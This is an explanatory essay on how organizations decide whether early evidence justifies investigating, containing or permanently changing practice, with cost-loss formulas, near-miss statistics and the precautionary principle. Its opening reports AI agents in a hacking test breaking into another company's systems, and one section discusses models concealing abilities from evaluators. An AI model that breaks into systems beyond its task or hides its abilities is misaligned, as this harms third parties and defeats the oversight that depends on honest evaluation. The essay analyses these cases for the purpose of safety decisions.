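# How organizations decide that a demonstrated capability is enough evidence to act

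## What does it mean for evidence to be enough to act on?

Organizations often learn of a danger before it hurts anyone. A researcher gets an attack to work in a laboratory, or an aircraft takes off with no runway to spare, and somebody has to decide whether that is enough reason to halt an operation, spend money or rewrite a rule.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced a decision of this kind on 27 June 2026. Its on-call staff traced a security alert to the company's own AI agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, with little or no human direction between steps), which were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI later reported that the staff had advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

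Whether the staff had enough evidence depends on what they needed it for. Looking harder at the agents' activity, pausing the test and rebuilding the test environment involve very different amounts of effort and disruption, so the same alert could easily justify a closer look without justifying a rebuild. How much evidence is enough depends on what the action involves and how bad things would be if the worry proved right. People who argue about early evidence often don't say which action they have in mind, and so misunderstand one another.

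### The terms

An *early signal* is any observation relevant to a harm that has not yet happened. A smell of gas in the kitchen is an early signal of an explosion, even if the smell turns out to come from the drains.

A *capability demonstration* is a test, experiment or published result showing that something can be done at least once, under stated conditions. If a locksmith opens your front door with a bent wire while you watch, you learn that a locksmith can open that door with that wire, in daylight and unhurried, but you still don't know whether a burglar could or would do the same.

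A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, at least partly by chance, as when a driver runs a red light and the crossing happens to be empty. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes it as a chain of events so nearly complete that one more event would have made it an accident. Under the international definition that the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) uses, an accident and a "serious incident" differ "only in the result". The AAIB's *30 years of investigating Serious Incidents* (2025) gives an example from Belfast in July 2017. A Boeing 737's flight computer had the outside temperature as −52°C when it was actually 16°C. Largely because of that error, the aircraft took off on 60% of its maximum thrust and struck a light 29 meters beyond the end of the runway. It flew on to Corfu undamaged, but a hill or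 building in its path would have made this an accident.

Investigators can grade how much chance helped prevent an accident. Hong Kong's air accident authority, the AAIA, counts only the defenses that worked or were still in reserve. It gives the worst grade for remaining protection to an event that only "providence" kept from becoming an accident.

An *action threshold* is the probability of harm above which a given action is worth its drawbacks. A 30% chance of rain is plenty of reason to carry an umbrella but not much reason to cancel a wedding. Cancelling the wedding has a higher threshold because it is much more disruptive.

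The *burden of proof* determines which side must produce evidence, and who gets their way if nobody can. Suppose two landlords have identical old balconies, and one keeps the balcony shut until an engineer declares it sound, while the other keeps it open until an engineer declares it unsafe. If no engineer ever comes, the first balcony stays shut and the second stays in use, even though nobody knows more about one than the other.

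Decisions about whether to act on evidence can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is action taken against a harm that was not going to occur, as when a family spends the night in a hotel because of a smell from the drains. A *missed alarm* is late action, or none, against a harm that did occur, as when a driver ignores the oil light until the engine seizes. Missed alarms are usually easier to recognize afterwards, because nothing happens whether a harm was prevented or was never coming.

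### A ladder of evidence

Early signals differ in how close they come to the harm itself. Suppose the worry is that a common door lock springs open when something strikes it hard. The evidence might arrive in six forms:

1. Theoretical argument. An engineer studies the drawings and reasons that a sharp knock ought to free the bolt.
2. Laboratory demonstration. Someone knocks open a lock clamped to a bench.
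3. Demonstration in realistic conditions. Someone does it to a lock on an ordinary front door, at night, in under a minute.
4. Near miss. A slamming shutter jolts a lock open while the family sleeps, and nobody tries the handle.
5. Deliberate use or accident. A burglar gets in this way.
6. Repeated harm. Burglars get in this way all over town.

The rungs are ordered by how close the evidence is to real harm, so evidence on a higher rung is not always more certain. A bench test that anyone can repeat may be better proof of a weak lock than a family finding the door ajar one morning, since they may have forgotten to lock it. The higher rungs add information about what happens outside the laboratory.

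Computer security has a shorter, official scale. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, sorts flaws into three levels: those with no evidence of attack and no public method of exploiting them, those with a public proof of concept (working code or a well-known technique), and those that attackers are using.

Institutions differ in how much evidence they require before they act. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) requires nearly the highest level. It keeps a catalog of flaws that federal agencies must repair by a deadline. Under the rules in CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, neither security research nor published proof-of-concept code is grounds for listing a flaw, even if the code works. A malicious attempt to exploit the flaw is grounds for listing, even if it fails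 or targets a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders.

The reason for waiting for an attack was the large number of flaws. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that set the repair deadlines, reported that attackers had used less than 4% of all known flaws, so an agency that rushed to fix everything would have put most of its effort into flaws that were never attacked. But the best argument against waiting comes from the same document, which reported that 42% of the flaws attackers did use were being used on the day of disclosure. Waiting for the first attack gives defenders no head start on those flaws.

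Air accident investigators will act on a near miss. Between mid-2003 and mid-2023 the AAIB ran field investigations into 126 accidents in commercial aviation (including a few emergency-service flights) and 279 incidents and serious incidents. It made safety recommendations after 65 of the accidents (52%) and 116 of the incidents (42%). Because accidents are rarer, nearly two thirds of the investigations that produced recommendations were into incidents. The evidence also tends to be better after an incident, because the aircraft is in one piece and the crew can explain what they did.

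An AAIB investigation takes some inspectors' time, while a CISA listing requires every federal civilian agency to fix the listed problem. The difference in when they act therefore doesn't show that CISA is reckless or that the AAIB is too quick to act.

### Four questions that a demonstration can leave open

The demonstration with the lock on the bench leaves open whether the trick works outside those conditions, how often it would work, who or what would use it, and whether anyone is exposed. The lock may hold on a real door, or it may spring open only one time in five hundred. Perhaps no burglar in the district knows the trick, or the only such lock in town is on an empty shed. Any of these would be a good reason to leave the lock alone, but each needs different evidence. A colleague who says "we have seen it work" and one who says "nobody would bother" are not yet disagreeing, because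 they are answering different questions.

US federal rules on software repair now separate the questions in much the same way. CISA's directive of 10 June (2026), which replaced the 2021 one, ranks repairs by whether the affected machine is exposed, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much damage they could do once inside. Agencies must fix the dangerous combinations quickly and may put off the rest. The amount of damage is an addition to the four questions, and it affects how high a probability one should tolerate.

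A locksmith's skill is no evidence of burglars' intentions, but an AI agent that has an ability may also be the one that uses it. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, the objectives and drives it may develop in training. They argue that nobody has a sound method for measuring propensities. That seems right in general, but a demonstration can still provide some evidence of a propensity. An agent that breaks into a machine nobody mentioned, rather than one it was asked to break into, has shown both an ability and, at least under those conditions, a tendency to use it.

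### What passed and failed tests establish

A successful test is about the strongest evidence there can be that something can be done. A model that has broken into a machine can break into at least that machine, under those conditions, and no later failure undoes the result. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound on ability. A failed test doesn't set an upper bound, because the tester may have used poor methods. In their old but clear example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common class of memory flaw on one test of security skills. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools that let a model work through a problem, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

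*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of what academic papers say about AI ability, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about the test set-up if it doesn't explain how the testers drew the ability out. As a remedy, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions, so that others know what nobody tried.

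Tests may miss an ability because they are poor or because the model conceals it. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) treats it as well known that tests give only a lower bound on ability, and adds a proof about concealment. A fluent French speaker can pass for a beginner by ignoring distinctions she hears, but a beginner cannot pass for fluent because he does not hear some of them. Similarly, a model that draws finer distinctions than its examiner, and can identify which ones the examiner misses, can answer as though it did not draw them. No test that looks only at behavior can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, so concluding from behavior alone that a model lacks an ability requires assuming that the model is not concealing it.

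A test that finds no harmful answers is weak evidence about whether a model can give one, but it may be good evidence about how often the model does. Kaur (2026) quantifies this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model gives a harmful answer to each prompt with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts has a 0.5% chance of giving none in a test of that size, so a clean result is strong evidence that the true rate is lower. For a model that gives one once in 1,000 prompts, the chance is 59%. At once in 10,000 it is 95%, so a clean result is almost no evidence against a rate that low.

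For rare harms, a single failure is much more informative than a clean run. Kaur finds that one observed failure carries about 26 times the weight of a clean run as evidence on whether a model's failure rate is one in 10,000 or half that. For common harms, a clean run is more informative than a failure.

These figures are reliable only if the test prompts resemble what the model will meet in use, which they often don't, and if the testers can find the problem when it is there. Kaur suggests checking the testers' ability with a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability and recording how often the procedure detects it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report the detection rate. Without that rate, readers can't judge how strongly a negative result suggests that the ability is absent.

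### Believing a claim and acting on it

Medicines regulators distinguish between having enough evidence to act on a claim and having enough to believe it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses "safety signal" for information that suggests a new link between a medicine and an event. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* includes a threshold for action in the definition by requiring that the link be likely enough "to justify verificatory action". EMA's *Signal management* states that a signal does not show that the medicine caused the harm, since the patient's illness or another drug may have done so. The agency therefore acts on claims it does not yet believe by checking them. It also gives special attention to reports of a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause, regardless of the statistics.

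An organization can also believe a claim without acting on it. CISA may be certain that attackers are using a flaw and still leave it out of the catalog, because it lists only flaws that have a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor.

An organization can act in three ways. It can *investigate*, which means spending effort to find out more. It can *contain*, which means limiting the possible damage with a temporary measure, such as pausing a test or grounding an aircraft, that can be reversed if the concern proves unfounded. Or it can *change practice for good*, which means permanently altering a design, a rule or a routine. The EMA's safety committee has options of all three kinds. It can ask the manufacturer for more data, recommend urgent restrictions, or have the product information rewritten. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated and decided against containment.

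Investigating usually requires the least evidence, containing a problem requires more, and making a permanent change requires the most. The order can vary, because pausing a test can take a minute while finding out what the agents in it were doing can take a month. When an investigation takes few resources, it can reasonably start on very little evidence. In July 2013, a fire broke out in a parked, unoccupied Boeing 787 at Heathrow. The event didn't meet the official definition of an accident or a serious incident, but the AAIB's chief inspector opened an investigation anyway. The investigators concluded that the fire had begun in the aircraft's emergency transmitter, where trapped battery wires had probably caused a short circuit. They made fourteen recommendations, and the manufacturer began redesigning the unit, a change that the evidence available on the day of the fire could not have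 justified.

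## How sure should an organization be before it acts?

A short calculation can put a number on how much more evidence a redesign needs than an investigation.

### The action threshold

Suppose a company fears a failure that would cost it $50 million. It could pause the operation for $200,000, and its engineers think the pause would prevent 80% of the loss. Write L for the loss, C for the cost of the action, e for the fraction of the loss that the action prevents, and p for the probability of the harm. If the company does nothing, its expected loss is pL. If it acts, it pays C for certain and still expects to lose the part that the action doesn't prevent, which is p(1 − e)L. Acting is cheaper on average when

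C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C/(eL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is 0.5% for the pause ($200,000 divided by $40 million) and 50% for a $20 million shutdown that would prevent the same share of the loss.

Weather forecasters have long used a simpler version, which assumes that acting prevents the whole loss, so the threshold is C/L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to 1922 and lists ratios from real decisions: 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchards, 1% to 12% for loading fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. Under this model, a council should send out the gritting trucks even when ice is quite unlikely. For actions that only reduce the damage, *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives the threshold as C/(L + C − M), where M is the organization's total cost and loss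 if it acts and the event happens anyway. Since M is C + (1 − e)L, this is the same as the formula above.

A manager who demands proof before agreeing to the pause is in effect setting the threshold near 100%, which would make sense only if the pause cost nearly as much as the harm it prevented. Here the pause is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.5%, and one credible demonstration may be enough to raise it that high. The pause is also reversible, so if the worry proves unfounded, the company can restart the operation and will have lost only $200,000.

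A *graduated response* is a series of increasingly expensive actions, each with its own action threshold. The table gives thresholds for three actions against the $50 million loss, first if the action prevents most of the loss, then if it prevents little.

| Action | Cost | Threshold if it prevents 80% of the loss | Threshold if it prevents 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | $200,000 | 0.5% | 4% |
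| Restricted operation | $2 million | 5% | 40% |
| Shutdown | $20 million | 50% | never worth it |

A company that puts the probability at 3% should pause if pausing would be effective, but should not yet shut down. Colleagues who disagree about whether the danger is "real" may still agree about the pause.

These thresholds come from comparing each action with doing nothing, but a company that can pause also has to choose between pausing and shutting down. Having a cheap partial measure available raises the standard of evidence for an expensive one. If the pause would prevent as much of the loss as the shutdown, there is never a reason to shut down. If the pause would prevent 30% of the loss and the shutdown 80%, the shutdown costs an extra $19.8 million and prevents an extra $25 million of loss, so it is better than the pause only when the probability is above 79%.

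### Living with false alarms

A low threshold means many false alarms. If the company pauses whenever the probability is 0.5%, it will pause for nothing 199 times out of 200. Two hundred pauses cost $40 million, which is what the one useful pause saves, so the company breaks even. At any higher probability, pausing saves more than it costs, though most of the pauses may still look unnecessary afterwards.

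People don't tolerate frequent false alarms for long. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004), Roulston and Smith apply the formula to Aesop's fable. Responding to a shout costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total, and a wolf would eat about three sheep, worth $600 in total, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to 90% of his shouts could then be false alarms, but Aesop's villagers stopped responding after two or three.

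If people respond less often as false alarms accumulate, whoever issues the warnings should wait for a probability above C/L, by an amount that depends on the audience. Under Roulston and Smith's simplest assumptions, the best threshold for a very cheap precaution rises from almost zero to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather. But when the event is rare and the audience is very impatient with false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5%, because people ignore most warnings anyway.

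This applies to an organization that depends on others to heed its warnings. A company that can pause its own equipment doesn't need to limit its pauses in the same way, although its staff may also tire of them.

### Waiting for more evidence

So far the company's only choices have been to act now or not at all, but usually it can also find out more first. Doctors have the same option when they can order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) showed that they then face two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat at once and spare the patient the risks of the test. Between the two, the doctor should test first. A test helps with the decision only if its result could change it, so both thresholds depend on how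 reliable and how risky the test is, as well as on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

An organization that waits for more evidence risks the harm happening first. Suppose the company thinks the failure is 60% likely, which is above the 50% threshold for a shutdown. Shutting down now has an expected cost of $26 million, which is $20 million for the shutdown plus a 60% chance of the $10 million loss it would not prevent. Suppose also that a month's investigation would establish whether the failure is coming, and that if it is, there is a one in four chance of it happening during that month. Waiting then has an expected cost of $21 million, plus the cost of the investigation. If the investigation costs less than $5 million, the company saves money by waiting even though the probability is above the threshold, because there is a 40% chance that a shutdown is unnecessary. If the chance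 of the failure happening during the month were above two in three instead of one in four, shutting down immediately would be better.

The company can do better still by pausing while it investigates. If a $200,000 pause prevents 80% of any loss during that month, the expected cost falls from $21 million to $15.2 million. Much of the value of a temporary measure comes from making it safer to wait, and a company that chooses between investigating and containing the risk, instead of doing both, will miss that benefit.

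An investigator also has to know when to stop gathering evidence. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis faced a problem like this while working as analysts for the US government during the Second World War, as Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. The statistician Abraham Wald set out the solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

An inspector has a batch of safety valves that is either good, with 1% of the valves sticking, or bad, with 10% sticking. She tests the valves one at a time, and after each test she works out how many times more probable the results so far would be if the batch were bad than if it were good. A stuck valve multiplies this ratio by 10, and a working valve divides it by 1.1. Before starting, she chooses α, the acceptable chance of condemning a good batch, and β, the acceptable chance of passing a bad one.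 She condemns the batch when the ratio reaches about (1 − β)/α, passes it when the ratio falls to about β/(1 − α), and otherwise tests another valve.

If she will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a missed one, the boundaries are 19.8 and 1/95. She rejects the batch if two of the first eighteen valves stick, and passes it if 48 in a row work. If she had fixed the number of tests in advance, she would often have kept testing after the answer was clear. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

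The proof is about the number of observations and doesn't account for the danger of making them. Testing valves on a bench hurts nobody, but when each observation is a flight that might crash, an organization may do better to stop flying and learn some other way.

Irreversible harm is a reason to act early, because delay may lose something that no later decision can recover. But when the action itself is irreversible, as when a company scraps a factory, there is a reason to wait, because acting early throws away the chance to learn that it was unnecessary. Many decisions involve both kinds of irreversibility. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, says that the reason to wait is often stronger in environmental policy, but re-examines that result for cases where damage becomes irreversible past a tipping point.

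An action can also become less effective over time. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for strong intervention may weaken as information improves. In their pandemic analogy, closing a border does the most good before the disease has spread, when the authorities know least about it. In the formula, this is a fall in e. If the company's pause would prevent 80% of the loss today but only 10% next month, its threshold will rise from 0.5% to 4%. A company that waits for the probability to reach 2% may therefore find that the pause is no longer justified.

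### Who decides how much evidence is enough?

The inspector had to choose her error rates before she tested any valves, and she could not work out the right rates from the valves themselves. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that all scientists are in this position. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. If he is right, making ethical judgments is part of a scientist's work.

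Three years later Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Take the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor is deciding whether to inoculate a child, and a vet is deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. If a scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, that verdict will then be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey's solution is for the scientist to tell both how probable the hypothesis is and let each decide whether to inoculate.

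In Richardson's weather data, five-day yes-or-no forecasts of whether more than a millimeter of rain would fall were of no use to people whose cost-loss ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6. Forecasts that gave a probability helped a much wider range of people, since each could act at their own threshold.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so still makes a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. This answer is a little hasty, since at some point the scientist has to write down a number. Jeffrey admitted that the objection was weighty and that the difficulties with his own view might be fatal to it, but he thought they could not save Rudner's view.

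A better objection to Jeffrey is that scientists make judgments long before they have a probability to report. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas finds these judgments in how scientists choose methods, record data and interpret it. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in such choices *inductive risk*. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, which regulators relied on for years. The researchers fed dioxin to rats for two years and looked for tumors in the females' livers. Pathologists have since examined the same slides at least twice more, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and at the paper industry's request in 1990, and got a different tumor count each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify some of the slides, so they voted. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules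 after that count.

Someone had to decide how to classify the borderline slides. Calling them all harmless would make dioxin look safer than it is and harm public health, while calling them all cancerous would make it look more dangerous than it is and cost industry money. Pathologists are usually not told which dose each rat received, but in this case liver damage visible under the microscope could reveal the two higher doses, and most of the borderline cases were in those groups. Larger studies would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

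Douglas concludes that scientists must weigh the consequences of error when they make such choices. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She agrees with critics that his argument was flawed but holds that, for practical reasons, advisers cannot avoid value judgments.

Jeffrey's advice still seems the right place for an organization to start. A safety team that reports "12%" tells managers more than one that reports "not proven", and it lets people who can see all the consequences weigh them. Douglas adds that the 12% may depend on how somebody classified a few doubtful cases. The team can report how it classified them and what the figure would have been if it had classified them differently. If that figure is 3% and the threshold for acting is 5%, the people who classified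 the doubtful cases have in practice decided whether the organization acts.

*The Environment and Disease* (1965), a lecture by the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, is the best-known statement of the practical rule. Hill was speaking to British specialists in occupational medicine about how to tell whether a working environment causes a disease. People mostly remember the lecture for nine considerations, such as how strong the association is and whether different investigators have found it in different places, but Hill said that none of them was essential. For example, he was satisfied that a Welsh nickel refinery had given its workers cancer, although nobody had identified the substance responsible. His evidence was that sixteen of about a thousand workers had died of lung cancer in ten years, when one such death was expected.

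At the end of the lecture, Hill said that scientists should judge evidence on its merits, regardless of the consequences, but that people who have to act may reasonably ask for different amounts of it for different decisions. Relatively slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, since little harm would follow if the suspicion was wrong. Fair evidence might be enough to replace an industrial oil that probably caused cancer. Very strong evidence would be necessary before people were made to burn a fuel they disliked, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoyed.

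Hill's three examples differ mainly in the cost of the action, C. They give less information about L, which matters because smoking kills so many people that the formula would allow quite expensive measures against it on less than very strong evidence. Hill's standard makes more sense for compelling people to stop smoking than for warning them. He did not mean it as an excuse for delay. He said that all scientific work is incomplete, but that this gives nobody the freedom to ignore the knowledge they already have or "to postpone the action that it appears to demand".

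### The precautionary principle

Many treaties and laws deal with incomplete evidence through the *precautionary principle*, which comes in weaker and stronger forms. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, contains a weak form. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is hard to disagree with, but it only rules out requiring 100% certainty and doesn't specify how much certainty is enough.

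A group of scientists, lawyers and activists put forward a stronger form of the precautionary principle in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. They argued that if an activity threatens health or the environment, society should take precautions even before anyone has fully established cause and effect, and the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof. Read strictly, this means the activity stops until someone shows it is safe.

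The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. A pesticide may poison people, so the principle forbids using it. But banning it may reduce harvests or drive farmers to a worse chemical, which could also harm health, so the principle forbids the ban too. Sunstein argues that people who find clear guidance in the principle have looked at only some of the risks.

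One defender, the philosopher Daniel Steel, proposes a test of consistency. A precaution is acceptable only if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also rule it out under the same standard of evidence. If there is good evidence that the pesticide causes cancer but only a guess that a ban would reduce harvests, a version that requires good evidence supports the ban and does not forbid it.

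Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, limits the principle to cases that meet three conditions. He would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when nobody has reliable probabilities, some of the options could end in disaster, and there is little to gain by taking the gamble. Jeffrey had discussed the same rule, called minimax, in 1956. He said that applying it to everything would be a policy of extreme pessimism, but he thought it was sometimes wise and complained that nobody had explained when. Gardiner's conditions are an attempt to explain when it is. Sunstein also accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

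Sunstein's objection succeeds against the strong form as a complete guide to what to do, but it is weaker against the strong form as a rule about who has to produce the evidence. Regulators already forbid companies to sell a new medicine until they have shown that it works and is acceptably safe. This does not paralyze medicine, because doctors can keep using the old treatments in the meantime, though some patients die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. The principle alone doesn't settle how much evidence to require from the company, which again depends on weighing the harm of allowing a drug too early against the harm of delaying it.

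### Where the formula fails

The calculation needs a probability and a loss, and for new dangers an organization may have neither. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They recommend leaving a margin of safety.

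An organization can make some decisions with only a rough estimate of the probability. Suppose the company's experts can say only that the probability of the $50 million failure is between 0.1% and 10%. A $20,000 safeguard that prevents 80% of the loss has a threshold of 0.05%, so it is worth having even at the lowest estimate. The $20 million shutdown is not worth it even at the highest estimate, because its threshold is 50%. A better estimate would help most with the decisions about the pause and restricted operation, whose thresholds of 0.5% and 5% fall inside the range.

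Uncertainty about the loss is harder to deal with. If the failure could cost $5 billion instead of $50 million, the threshold for the shutdown drops from 50% to 0.5%. With a large enough guess for L, someone can justify almost any precaution on almost no evidence. A very low threshold that depends on a guess about L is therefore a reason to examine the guess before spending $20 million on the shutdown.

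The formula also compares averages, so it doesn't account for the risk that a single loss would bankrupt the company. Richardson notes that the simple model assumes a decision-maker who cares only about long-run average expense. Stephenson has calculated both the average total loss and how much the total varies around it. A company that could not survive the $50 million loss has good reason to pause at a probability below 0.5%.

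The most common problem may be that the people who pay C are not the people who would suffer L. In Douglas's dioxin case, too much regulation would have cost industry money, while too little would have harmed the public. Suppose that $45 million of the $50 million loss would fall on the company's customers and neighbors. If the company counts only its own $5 million, its threshold for the pause rises from 0.5% to 5%, and the shutdown is not worth it even if the failure is certain. This can happen even if nobody at the company is careless or dishonest. Making the company liable for the whole $50 million would bring its threshold for the pause back down to 0.5%, provided that it expected to have to pay.

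## What does a near miss tell us, and why is it often read as good news?

An action threshold is useful only if the organization has some idea of how probable the harm is. A near miss is valuable evidence because it can change that estimate a great deal without anyone being hurt. Yet people often feel safer after a near miss, sometimes with some justification.

### How much one near miss should change

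Suppose the company that fears a $50 million failure works in batches, or runs, and doesn't know which of two kinds of system it has. A fragile system has a near miss in 10% of runs and a disaster in 2%. A robust one has a near miss in 1% of runs and a disaster in 0.1%. The company's engineers think there is a 20% chance that theirs is fragile, so the chance of a disaster on the next run is

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.48%

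This is just below 0.5%, the threshold at which the company's $200,000 pause becomes worthwhile.

Then the system has a near miss. Among 1,000 companies in the same position, about 200 would have fragile systems, and 20 of those would have a near miss on a given run. Of the 800 with robust systems, 8 would. Since 20 of the 28 near misses happen in fragile systems, the chance that this company's system is fragile has risen from 20% to about 71%. The chance of a disaster on the next run has tripled to 1.46%. The company should now pause, though the risk is still well below the 5% that would justify restricted operation.

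Statisticians call this Bayesian updating, and the calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that the system is fragile start at 1 to 4. Near misses are ten times as common in fragile systems, so one near miss multiplies the odds by ten, making them 10 to 4.

The answer depends on what the company writes down after the run.

| Entry in the log after one run | Chance that the system is fragile | Chance of disaster on the next run |
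|---|---|---|
| (before the run) | 20% | 0.48% |
| "Nothing unusual happened" | 18% | 0.45% |
| "No disaster" | 19.7% | 0.47% |
| "Near miss" | 71% | 1.46% |
| "Disaster" | 83% | 1.68% |

A company that logs a near miss as "no disaster" becomes slightly more confident in its system and carries on. The added confidence would be justified if the engineers knew only that no disaster had occurred, because such runs are a little more common in robust systems. But they also know how close the run came to disaster, and the log entry omits this. In this example, a near miss is almost as informative as a disaster, and it would take about twenty uneventful runs to bring the estimate back to where it started.

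Tracking near misses also makes the uneventful runs more informative. A hundred runs without a disaster would lower the chance of fragility from 20% to 3.5%, but if those runs had no near misses either, it would fall to almost nothing.

All these figures depend on near misses being ten times as common in fragile systems. If they were twice as common, at 10% and 5%, one near miss would raise the chance of fragility to 33%, and if they were equally common, it would not change the chance at all. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman raises this problem in a column for industrial hygienists, *Warning, or False Alarm?* (2014). After a tank explodes, investigators look for earlier near misses and nearly always find some. Often nobody can say whether that tank had more of them than the tanks that never exploded, because nobody catalogued the near misses at the other tanks. Hindsight also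 makes the ones at the exploded tank look like obvious warnings.

A system that has had several near misses is not "overdue" for a disaster either. Sandman treats that belief as a form of the gambler's fallacy and thinks safety professionals are especially prone to it. The company in the example has learned only that its risk was probably higher all along.

### When a near miss is good news

A near miss shows both that trouble started and that it stopped short of harm. In the example, trouble starts in 12% of a fragile system's runs and 1.1% of a robust system's, so the start of trouble multiplies the odds of fragility by almost 11. Once trouble starts, it stops short of disaster 83% of the time in a fragile system and 91% in a robust one, so stopping is mildly reassuring and multiplies the odds by about 0.92. Multiplying the two gives the factor of ten.

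People who find a near miss reassuring are right that it is evidence the defenses hold, but here that good news is much smaller than the bad news that trouble started. The good news is larger when people already know how often trouble starts but not how often it ends badly. Sandman imagines workers who have "almost exploded the tank" hundreds of times without an explosion. They take each new near miss as more evidence that the defenses hold. A safety professional, who believes that a known share of such events end in explosions, worries about the same near miss. Sandman suggests that this is why the two groups misunderstand each other, though he says he has found no study that tests the idea.

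The workers' reasoning holds only while conditions stay the same. When two nurses in Dallas caught Ebola from a patient in 2014, Sandman pointed out that every nurse has broken infection-control rules at some time without anyone becoming infected. Nurses could easily conclude that the rules leave plenty of room for error. That may have been roughly true of the diseases they usually dealt with, but Ebola left much less room.

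### How much a clean record can rule out

Even hundreds of harmless outcomes don't rule out a significant risk. As with test prompts, the chance of n runs without an event of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the largest p still compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. That gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After a hundred runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be nearly 3%.

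*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting complication rates of zero for the new keyhole operations. It works for more than about 30 cases, provided they are independent and alike. Under the rule, the company would need 600 runs without a disaster before the upper limit fell to 0.5%, the threshold for a pause. If Sandman's workers have almost exploded the tank 300 times, up to 1% of such events could still end in an explosion. In a plant that has one such event every day, that could mean an average of one explosion every 100 days.

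The rule of three gives an upper limit, and people go wrong when they use it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old dye caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule allows a reaction rate of up to 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's. But the doctors know more than the 167 results. If they start out expecting the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure that it is no more than five times as risky, their upper limit after 167 clean cases is 0.11%. This result depends on the starting assumption, so they need to state it.

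Using a high estimate of a test's false-positive rate to be cautious can make a warning look weaker than it is. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Nobody knew the test's false-positive rate, because there had never been a false positive. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 3 in 13,000. With that figure, and a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, the chance that Casey was ill was about 2%. Winkler and colleagues preferred an estimate of 1 in 14,000, based on the record and on medical experts' opinions, which made the chance about 5%. The "cautious" figure made Casey's result less credible because it assumed that false positives were more common. An organization whose alarm has never gone off before could make the same mistake.

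### How nuclear regulators score near misses

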